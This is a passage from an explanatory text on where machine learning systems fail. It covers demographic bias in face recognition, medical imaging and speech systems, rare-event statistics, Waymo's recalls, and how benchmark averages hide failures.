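The length of the watch list matters too. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by the scientist who presents NIST's tests, gives the standard formula:

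false alert rate = 1 − (1 − m)^N ≈ N × m

Here m is the chance that the software wrongly matches two particular strangers, and N is the number of faces on the list. The approximation holds when N × m is small. False matches occur mostly within a group, so it helps to count each group's faces separately. If the list holds 10,000 faces from each group, the rates in the table follow from an m of one in 10 million for group A and one in a million for group B. If the police add 10,000 more faces from group B, that group's false alert rate roughly doubles to 2%, and it receives about 200 of 290 false alerts. Some algorithms do not follow this formula, and only a full test can measure their rates.

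### Face recognition since *Gender Shades*

Public concern about these differences grew after *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested how well three companies' programs could tell men's faces from women's in photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. Any program's highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A follow-up the next year found that the same companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to between 1.5% and 17%.

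Classifying a face as male or female is a different task from recognising a person. In 2019, NIST tested 189 recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs. It found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. The results varied greatly between algorithms.

Large differences remain in NIST's current tests. In one example from its guide to the results, updated in December 2025, East Asian women had about 200 times as many false alarms per search as Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women was 19 times that of Eastern European women, and in a third, no group's rate was more than three times theirs.

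These ratios partly reflect the makeup of NIST's test database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. A rough correction for group size, using the formula above, lowers the ratio of 200 to about 60 and raises the ratio of 19 to about 50. NIST warns against applying its false alarm rates to other databases.

One-to-one comparisons avoid this complication. Grother shows that one algorithm, at a fixed threshold, wrongly matched about one in 24,000 pairs of men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland and one in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana. Most algorithms still have such differences. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits the idea that training data matter, although the developers' methods may differ in other ways.

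### The software behind British police searches

British police use face recognition to search the Police National Database for people in photographs connected with crimes. A false match puts people already in the database at risk, because an officer may treat one of them as a suspect.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software behind these searches, version 5.5 of Cognitec's product. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 police custody images, with equal numbers from six groups. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But such a search always returns someone, even when the right person is not in the database.

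These are some of the results with a threshold. A false positive occurs when a search for someone who isn't in the database still returns a candidate. The hit rate is the share of searches for someone in the database that find the right person.

| | False positives at 0.80 | False positives at 0.85 | Hit rate at 0.80 | Hit rate at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
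| Asian | 4.0% | 0.2% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.6% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives for any group, but it missed more people, most often Black men. Whether the software works badly for a group therefore depends on the threshold and on which error matters more.

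Who the police search for also affects who gets falsely matched. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrest figures, the shares became 9% and 29%. It concluded that the choice of search images can matter more than bias in the algorithm. Black women were still overrepresented, since they account for only about 1% of the arrests in those figures, while white men account for about 69%. Some of the excess comes from the test database, where Black women make up a sixth of the custody images, probably a far larger share than in the real database.

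Police leaders had already tried a higher threshold, but they reversed that decision after forces complained about getting fewer potential suspects, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

This looks like a serious drawback, but it is unclear how many real suspects the police missed. Some of the missing matches must have been false. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the overall hit rate only from 99.0% to 91.9%, but true matches may score lower in practice because police images are often worse than the laboratory's clear photographs.

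The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police, in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Cognitec said that later versions of its software had greatly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

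The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the laboratory found a hit rate of 100% and no significant demographic variation in the algorithm's performance. This is a much better result, but the groups' error rates may still differ. In the Cognitec test, the error rates at 0.85 were 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people, a difference the laboratory considered too small to be significant.

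### Fairness at one hospital and at the next

A developer can reduce the gap in a medical model's error rates between groups, but the improvement may disappear at another hospital. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on data from a Boston hospital. They varied the disease, the training method and the trait used to compare patients (age, sex, race, or sex and race together). They mainly measured the difference between groups in the share of ill patients whom a model missed.

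Ordinary training left large gaps between patient groups. For an enlarged heart, the rate of missed cases differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some training methods nearly eliminated the gap on Boston patients with little loss of AUC. One of these methods penalises a network if a second network can predict a patient's group from the first network's internal numbers.

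The researchers then tested the models on five collections from other places. Models with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness transferred less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of disease and trait, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relation was positive but weak.

A model trained at Stanford had almost no gap between the sexes when deciding whether an X-ray was normal. On Boston patients, the rate at which it called ill patients healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. The Boston hospital could not have predicted the resulting 3.2-point gap from the Stanford results.

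Models whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' groups had smaller gaps on outside data, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest gap on their original data. This is useful when a developer has no outside data, but it is an average over 42 combinations. The paper's tiny p-values seem to come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same results, so they overstate how certain the advantage is.

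Large pretrained models have not removed the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a chest X-ray foundation model on 48 findings in a Spanish dataset. The share of missed cases differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 findings, and between the youngest and oldest adults by more than 20 percentage points for 45 findings. The pattern across findings is hard to dismiss, although individual gaps are uncertain because some findings appeared in little more than 100 images.

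### Accents, dialects and languages

All of these causes except the single threshold also have examples in language. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from five large American companies on interviews. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The rate was also much higher for Black speakers when both groups said the same phrases, so pronunciation mattered as well as vocabulary and grammar.

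Training on more speech helps, but accents still cause errors. For a 2023 test, Ramon Sanabria and colleagues recorded conversations in many English accents. The best system, trained on 680,000 hours of speech, had a word error rate of 19.7%, compared with 2.7% on American English read aloud. Conversation is harder to transcribe than reading, so accent explains only part of that difference.

Meta published speech recognition results for more than 1,600 languages in November 2025. The character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, was below 10% for 78% of the languages, and for only 36% of those with less than ten hours of training recordings. Newer systems may do better, but the comparison shows how much the amount of data matters within one system.

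In a 2019 study, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on human ratings to detect offensive posts were up to twice as likely to label posts by African Americans as offensive as posts by others. Raters marked fewer posts in African American English as offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a post was likely to be in. Because the bias came from the ratings, adding more posts rated the original way would have reinforced it.

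Dialect can also change a language model's judgement of a person. In a 2024 study, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models text in African American English or Standard American English and asked them to decide hypothetical court cases. The models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of Standard American English 62.1% of the time. These models are several generations old, so the figures should not be applied to current ones, but the same method can still be used to test for this bias.

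For language models, the tokeniser plays a role similar to a sensor's. It cuts text into the short pieces that the model processes. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues reported in 2023 that the same text could need up to 15 times as many pieces in one language as in another. Speakers of languages that need more pieces pay more and wait longer, and less of their text fits into the model's input.

The gap between languages on knowledge tests has narrowed. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 answered 85.5% of questions correctly in English and 62.0% in Telugu, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers. In 2025 it reported that GPT-5 answered about 91% correctly in Spanish, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba. Part of the improvement may come from better translations, since software translated the earlier test and professional translators translated the later one.

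### The dispute over remedies

The most popular proposal is to collect more representative data. The skin-disease results support this, and the added data can help a scarce group without making results worse for anyone else. However, it does little to correct biased labels or sensors, and collecting it can cause harm. In 2019, the New York Daily News reported that contractors for Google had offered homeless Black people in Atlanta $5 gift cards for scans of their faces. Supporters can reply that the remedy is consent and fair pay, and the British laboratory obtained its volunteers' informed consent.

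Setting a separate threshold for each group is quicker because it needs no retraining. At 0.80, white women in the British test had a false positive rate of 0.1% and a hit rate of 98.6%. Black women would need a threshold above 0.85 to reach the same false positive rate, and their hit rate would then be between 90.1% and 98.0%. The higher threshold would protect innocent Black women in the database but make it harder to find those who are guilty or missing. The software would also have to guess each person's ethnicity, which many people would find objectionable in a police system. Raising the threshold for everyone would avoid the guessing but lower the hit rate in every group.

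Hospitals already record age and sex, so separate thresholds are easier for them to use. The objection in hospitals is that equal error rates do not make an alarm equally reliable for every group, because precision also depends on how common the disease is in each one.

Yang and colleagues also warn of "leveling down", where a model's performance becomes more equal across groups because it gets worse for the better-served group. If sensitivity is 90% for men and 80% for women, lowering the men's figure to 80% closes the gap without helping anyone. A hospital should therefore check each group's actual error rates as well as the difference between them.

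Others argue that some systems should not be in use at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches by March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Federal regulators also banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. False positives had been more common in stores that mainly served Black and Asian communities. Another objection is that police or shops might use even perfectly accurate software to watch some communities more closely than others.

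The industry replies that the public debate exaggerates the technical problem. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell such systems, argues that modern software is highly accurate and that the poor algorithms in NIST's tests are less likely to reach the market. The ratio between two groups' error rates can indeed be large even when both rates are very small. But British police were still using an outdated version with a false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women at one setting, so we can't safely assume that only the best software is in use.

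Police forces can also point out that officers check every candidate before acting. That is a real safeguard, but Grother notes that people struggle to compare unfamiliar faces, especially when they are tired, untrained or looking at faces from a group they rarely see. Counting wrongful arrests would not settle the dispute either, because nobody knows how many searches the police made, how many crimes those searches solved or how many false matches went unrecorded.

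## Rare objects and events

Engineers who know that a group is scarce in their data can collect more examples of it. Rare events are harder to collect because there are so many kinds and nobody has a complete list. A driving system may encounter a sofa on the road, a mounted police officer and a loose horse in one month, and three quite different things in the next, so collecting more data helps only slowly.

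### How much is still missing

A simple formula estimates how often a system will meet something that its data never contained. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on German codes during the war. Suppose a company has recorded n clips of driving and sorted them by kind of event, and n₁ kinds appear in exactly one clip each. The Good-Turing estimate is

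chance that the next clip shows a new kind ≈ n₁ / n

If we remove one clip from the collection at random, the chance that its kind doesn't appear in the rest is n₁/n, because n₁ of the n clips are the only ones of their kind. The next clip from the road is in almost the same position as the removed clip, so the chance that its kind is new to the collection is about n₁/n.

If 400 kinds of object or event each appear exactly once in a million clips, the chance that a new clip shows a kind absent from that million is 400 in a million, or 0.04%. At that rate, a fleet that records ten million clips a day would record about 4,000 such clips daily.

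What happens as the collection grows depends on how many rare kinds exist. If there were only a few thousand, the fleet would soon have seen each of them several times, and n₁ would fall towards zero. With a long tail, new kinds keep turning up and n₁ keeps rising. Here is the same example if n₁ grows with the square root of the number of clips:

| Clips collected | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next clip is new | New-kind clips a day |
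|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 400 | 0.04% | 4,000 |
| 10 million | about 1,260 | about 0.013% | about 1,260 |
| 100 million | 4,000 | 0.004% | 400 |

If the number of kinds of objects and events seen exactly once (n₁) grows as the square root of the amount of data, a hundred times as much data makes surprises only ten times rarer. If the company also puts a hundred times as many cars on the road, the whole fleet encounters ten times as many surprises a day. The company can check the square-root assumption by counting n₁ as it collects more data.

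The estimate assumes that future clips come from the same distribution as past ones, so it will be too low when the fleet moves to a new city. It also depends on how finely someone sorts the clips, since sorting them finely enough makes every clip unique. And it counts all new kinds alike, though most are harmless. For example, a man in a chicken costume is a new kind of pedestrian, but a car that avoids pedestrians will probably avoid him too.

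### Ordinary conditions in rare combinations

Many rare cases contain nothing unusual except the combination. Suppose it is dark in 30% of clips and raining hard in 5%, a lane is closed in 2%, and a police officer is directing traffic in 0.1%. If these conditions are independent, all four occur together in

0.3 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.0000003

of clips, or three in ten million. The fleet in the example would meet about three such scenes a day, while a training set of a million clips would have a 74% chance of containing none.

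The number of combinations also grows very quickly as conditions are added. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent give 1,048,576 combinations, so a million clips could not include every one.

The multiplication assumes that the conditions are independent, which is a simplification. Rain and police officers probably occur together more often than it suggests, because storms knock out traffic lights and police then go to the junctions. A model also doesn't need training examples of every combination, since one that has learned to handle rain and to recognise an officer may well manage both at once. Combinations are most dangerous when one condition changes the right response to another, as when a car should stop at a green light because an officer is holding up a hand.

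### Why training gives rare classes little weight

A model may learn little from rare cases even when they are in its training data. One reason is class imbalance, where some classes have far more training examples than others. Training to minimize average error gives the rare classes little weight. If one image in 10,000 shows a school bus with its stop arm out, getting all of those images right instead of wrong lowers the average error by only 0.01 percentage points.

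Object detectors have an extreme version of this problem, because they check many thousands of positions in each image and nearly all are empty background. A common loss for one position is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the detector gives to the correct answer. If p is 0.99 at 100,000 background positions and 0.1 at ten real objects, the background positions contribute a loss of about 0.01 each, or 1,000 in total, while the objects contribute 2.3 each, or 23 in total. About 98% of the loss then comes from positions that the detector already gets right.

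Ziwei Liu and colleagues measured the effect of class imbalance in 2019. They removed training images from ImageNet until its 1,000 classes had between 5 and 1,280 each, then tested on the same number of images from every class. An ordinary small network was right 40.9% of the time on classes with more than 100 training images and 0.4% of the time on classes with fewer than 20. Networks that start from broad pretraining do much better, so these figures show the direction of the effect but not its current size.

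Some of this error comes from the decision rule and not from what the model has learned. Suppose a rare class makes up one case in 1,000, and the evidence in an image favours it over the common class by 50 to 1. The odds that the image belongs to the rare class are then 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%. A model that picks the more probable class will choose the common one, and in such cases it will be right about 95% of the time.

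Choosing the most probable class is a poor rule when one mistake is much worse than the other. If passing a school bus is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for nothing, a car should stop whenever the probability of a bus is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The developer can lower the threshold without retraining the model. But a low threshold causes more needless stops, which are dangerous on a fast road, and no threshold helps if the model was trained on too few examples to distinguish the rare class from the common one.

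### Five sources of corner cases in driving

In 2021, Florian Heidecker, Jasmin Breitenstein and colleagues proposed a scheme that sorts corner cases in driving by where the unusual element lies. With a later addition for the model itself, it has five main parts:

- The sensor. Mud covers part of a lens, or low sun whites out the picture, as in some of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating.
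- A single object. In 2017 Volvo reported that kangaroos confused its animal detector, which it had developed in Sweden. The software judged distance by where an animal stood on the ground, so a kangaroo in mid-hop seemed farther away than it was.
- The scene. A lorry carries a load of traffic lights down a motorway. Lorries and traffic lights are both common, but not in that arrangement.
- A sequence of events. California's highway police sometimes slow all the traffic behind them by weaving across every lane with their lights on. As Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, explains, they do this to clear debris or an accident ahead. A single image would show only a police car in a lane.
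- The model. An input can look ordinary to people and still fall on the wrong side of the line that a model has drawn between two classes.

Engineers have paid the last source little attention, according to *Corner cases in machine learning processes*. The paper's example is a classifier that distinguishes 30 km/h signs from no-overtaking signs, with samples from Germany and Scandinavia. The Swedish signs have a yellow background, while the German ones have a white background. A classifier trained in Germany might be uncertain about the Swedish signs, even though the difference would hardly trouble a German driver. Such cases depend on the particular model, and retraining can change which images are difficult, so people can't find them by looking for strange pictures.

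The scheme is useful for planning what data to collect, but it mostly concerns perception. A car can perceive a rare object correctly and still do the wrong thing. Waymo's recalls are the best public record of such failures.

### Waymo and school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. When it decides that its software has a safety defect, it files a recall report with NHTSA. The "recall" is usually a software update, since Waymo owns the cars.

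American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, after media reports, NHTSA opened the inquiry *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). That December, Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles.

A long-standing feature keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way, while the bus's stop signals were still active.

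The cars had detected the bus and, in many cases, begun to respond correctly. The fault came from the interaction of two features that each made sense. It appeared only after an update, so any earlier test of the cars around school buses would have been out of date by mid-September, when Waymo deployed the update widely.

The first event that Waymo later traced to this fault occurred on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a correction on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the corrections sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

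On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car passed another school bus in Austin, in clear weather on a dry road. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the event from video. The empty Waymo, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

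The car would have obeyed the law if it had waited until the lights stopped flashing. A remote worker is a sensible safeguard when a car is stuck, but here the worker's answer undid a correct precaution that the software had already taken. The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker answered as they did.

Five other vehicles, none identified as automated, passed the same bus during that stop. Human drivers do this often. An association of American school transport officials estimates that it happens about 40 million times a school year, based on one-day counts by bus drivers.

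On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's correction had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta had recorded six more.

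Those facts don't establish that the correction failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and the new inquiry came nearly a year after that. Most of the incidents could therefore have happened after the replacement even if they had become less frequent. NHTSA has kept the total count confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. The January case also had a different immediate cause, a wrong human answer, which a change to the priority feature would not have prevented.

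Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging if true, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a ticket.

NHTSA is investigating a Waymo car that struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026.

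### A flooded road

In the second case, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road that it could not safely cross. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, any of them might slow down for such water but not stop.

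Here the software detected the water but slowed down instead of stopping. The filing does not explain why. A plausible reason is that water hides the road surface, so a puddle 5 centimetres deep can look much like a flood 50 centimetres deep. Puddles are far more common, and stopping in a fast lane can cause a rear-end crash. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise for a deep puddle, but in a flood the car still ends up in the water.

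Training on average loss would tend to favour that compromise, because nearly every wet road in the data is passable. It is unknown whether this happened at Waymo, and the fault could equally be in a rule that an engineer wrote.

On the same day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

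### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering rides on freeways in November 2025. Freeways have few pedestrians and no junctions, so most of the driving is simpler than in a city. Roadworks are an exception, because cones and temporary signs override the permanent markings and the map.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes 13 entries into work zones. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said that in the May events the software had failed to recognise the work zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

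These causes need different remedies. More pictures of cones could help a car that does not recognise a work zone, but would not help one that recognises the cones and treats the vehicle beside it as the greater danger. The update that Waymo began to install on 16 June addressed both causes. It also made cars slow down when they might be in a work zone and gave remote workers more ability to help.

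Waymo's cars run the same software, so a road layout that misleads one is likely to mislead the next, whereas a human driver may well correctly read a closed ramp that the previous driver misread. A cluster of seven entries in a day may therefore be a single failure repeated seven times. The shared software also means that one good update improves every car.

Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that none of these entries caused a collision or injury. Waymo suspended freeway driving in May and began resuming it on 25 June.

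The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, when cars entered an active work zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280, and it briefly drove onto the shoulder.

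California barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited repeated entries into active work zones despite earlier corrective steps. Waymo replied that the events on Highway 101 involved no collisions or injuries and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. It also stopped using freeways elsewhere in the country.

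On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. The recall over closed freeway lanes had no final remedy as of late November. The other concerned people directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed an update for it on 6 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to this second recall, in which a car followed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked the officer from view.

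Waymo has not published the details of that collision, but the most natural reading of its short description is that the software failed to retain an instruction. A person who has just seen an officer signal "stop" knows that the instruction still applies when a van hides the officer. Software that responds only to what is currently visible would no longer follow it.

Hogan argues that such cases are hard because driving is social as well as rule-based, and people improvise when a road is blocked or the lights fail. He expects Waymo to solve them one at a time, "recall by recall". That may work for problems that recur in much the same form. But the closed-lane incidents returned within about four months of the June update, which is a reason for caution, although nobody outside Waymo knows whether the cars made the same mistake in autumn as in spring.

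### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's general answer to these problems is that its cars crash far less often than people do. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* quotes a statement on the recall by Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who said that the company has "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers".

That matches a peer-reviewed comparison that Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They examined 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the crash rates with estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

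| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% fewer |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% fewer |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 96% fewer |
| Suspected serious injury or death | 85% fewer |

The last figure is the least certain because serious crashes are rare. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 99%. Rivers cites a newer figure from Waymo of 95% fewer serious crashes.

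Waymo employees wrote the study, and estimates for human drivers require adjustments because people do not report every minor crash to the police. Neither point seems likely to explain differences this large. Companies must report crashes of automated cars to NHTSA, and serious injuries seldom go unreported, whoever is driving. Waymo's cars were probably much safer than the average human driver on the streets in the study.

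This record is compatible with the recalls because the two measure different things. A car that passes a school bus or drives through a work zone without crashing adds nothing to the crash count, but it still exposes people to danger. If one in 100,000 school bus passes led to a child being hit, a hundred uneventful passes would reveal almost nothing about the risk.

The study also ended before the events in the recalls. Its last miles were driven seven months before the August 2025 release that caused the school-bus fault. It covered city streets but not freeways, so California cannot use its results to judge whether Waymo is safe around roadworks at freeway speed.

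A fairer test would divide the number of illegal passes by the number of stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered, and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers on the same routes. Waymo can count those encounters from its own recordings, and many school buses carry cameras that film every vehicle passing the stop arm. The same calculation for closed freeway lanes would need the number of closures the cars approached, including those they handled correctly.

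## Why average benchmark scores hide failures

A benchmark can fail to reveal a weakness because it leaves out the difficult cases, or because it includes too few of them to change the average much. Both happen easily with rare cases, such as a stopped school bus.

### How hard cases drop out

Benchmark builders usually start with whatever data they can get. For ImageNet, that meant photographs from Flickr and other image searches. People take such photographs on purpose, so the subject tends to be in focus and near the middle. A camera on a car or in a forest also records animals half out of the frame.

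The next step is cleaning, because many search results don't show the object they should. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains that ImageNet's builders showed each candidate image to several paid workers and kept it only if a convincing majority agreed that it showed the named object. This is sensible, since nobody can mark an answer without knowing the correct one, but it also removes correctly labelled photographs that are hard to recognise.

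Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, measured how much the strictness of this step matters. They collected new photographs from Flickr, asked at least ten workers to judge each one, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand. From the same pool they assembled three test sets of 10,000 images:

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who picked each image | Average accuracy compared with the original test |
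|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | 11.8 points lower |
| At least 70% of workers picked the image | 85% | 3.2 points lower |
| The ten most-picked images of each class | 93% | 2.1 points higher |

The choice of images changed the score by about 14 points. That is roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet (2012) and a few networks tuned to match it.

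Medical test sets can leave out hard cases in the same way. The stored photographs used to test Google's eye-screening model included no unclear images like those Thai clinics later supplied.

Many builders also balance the classes, which makes a small test set more informative but means it no longer reflects real prevalence. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study of neck fractures that used 50 patients with a fracture and 50 without. On outside patients, the model had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 70%. These rates give a precision of 74% in a balanced set, but only 13% if 5% of patients have a fracture.

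Random splitting can also hide failures by putting images of the same patient in both the training and test sets. Suppose a collection holds ten images of each patient, and software assigns each image at random to the training set (80%) or the test set (20%). For any test image, the chance that none of the patient's other nine images went into training is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The model can then score well by recognising patients from the training set. Zech and colleagues avoided this by splitting their data by patient, but such a split still leaves images from the same hospital, with its scanners and labelling habits, in both sets.

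### What an average leaves out

Suppose a model errs on 20% of cases in one group and on 2% of all other cases. If the group makes up 5% of the benchmark, the average error is

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%

At a clinic where the group makes up 40% of users, it is

0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 2% = 9.2%

The error rate has more than tripled, although the model does exactly as well on each kind of case as before.

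An update that improves a model's benchmark score can even make the model less accurate in use. Suppose an update lowers the majority's error from 2% to 1.5% and raises the group's from 20% to 25%. The benchmark error falls from 2.9% to 2.7%, so the developer releases the update. At the clinic, the error rises from 9.2% to 10.9%.

Researchers can report a model's error rate separately for a known group, as they often do for sex, age and skin tone, but this is harder when nobody has labelled the group. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) named this problem "hidden stratification". It occurs when a class contains subtypes that the labels do not distinguish. A model can then fail on one subtype while scoring well on the class as a whole.

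X-rays of collapsed lungs, for example, include two subtypes, those with a chest tube and those without. If 80% of the collapsed-lung images in a test set show a tube, and the model detects 97% of those but only 62% of the rest, its overall sensitivity for collapsed lungs is still 90%.

The 2019 paper found performance differences of up to 20% on medically important subtypes, and it describes three ways to look for them. Experts can write a fuller list of subtypes and relabel the test set, but this finds only the subtypes they think of. They can also look for patterns in the model's errors, which depends on someone noticing them. The third way is to have software group similar images and compare the groups' error rates.

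The last method needs no new labels, but it can miss some failures, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). The software usually compares images by a network's internal numbers, and training tends to make those numbers leave out details irrelevant to the network's task. A slight difference in how a machine recorded an image may therefore affect some answers but be too faint for the software to group the affected images. Checking the results by recorded facts does not solve this problem, because, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes, failures do not always follow the facts that developers have.

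### The dispute over benchmark progress

These problems would matter less if models that do better on a benchmark also did better everywhere else, because developers would then only need to keep raising the score. Researchers have argued about this link since 2019, when Recht and colleagues tested existing models on new images they had collected for an ImageNet test set.

On the set meant to match the original, accuracy was about 11 to 14 points lower. The model with the highest original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. One possible reason was that years of competition had tuned the models to the old test images. In that case, the newest models should have gained little on new ones. Instead, the order of the models barely changed, and a straight line described the results well (in percentage points):

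new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model with 70% on the old images would get about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model with 80% would get 68.6%. Ten points of progress became eleven. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, despite their efforts to match the originals. (They could not rule out that tuning had raised every old score by a similar amount.)

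Engstrom and colleagues worked out why the match had failed. Recht's team had matched images by the share of workers who picked them, and with about ten workers per image, that share depends partly on luck. Similarly, if you flip each coin in a large pile of fair coins ten times, a few may land heads every time. Those fair coins have the same record as trick coins that always land heads, but the fair coins will average five heads in their next ten flips.

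Most of the Flickr candidates were less clear than ImageNet's images, so many of those that matched had also scored high by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, an average of 85.2% said the label fit for the original images, compared with 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

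This removes most of the evidence that the models failed on equivalent new photographs. It also confirms that the scores are very sensitive to cleaning, because a difference of less than five points in the workers' agreement accounted for about eight points of accuracy.

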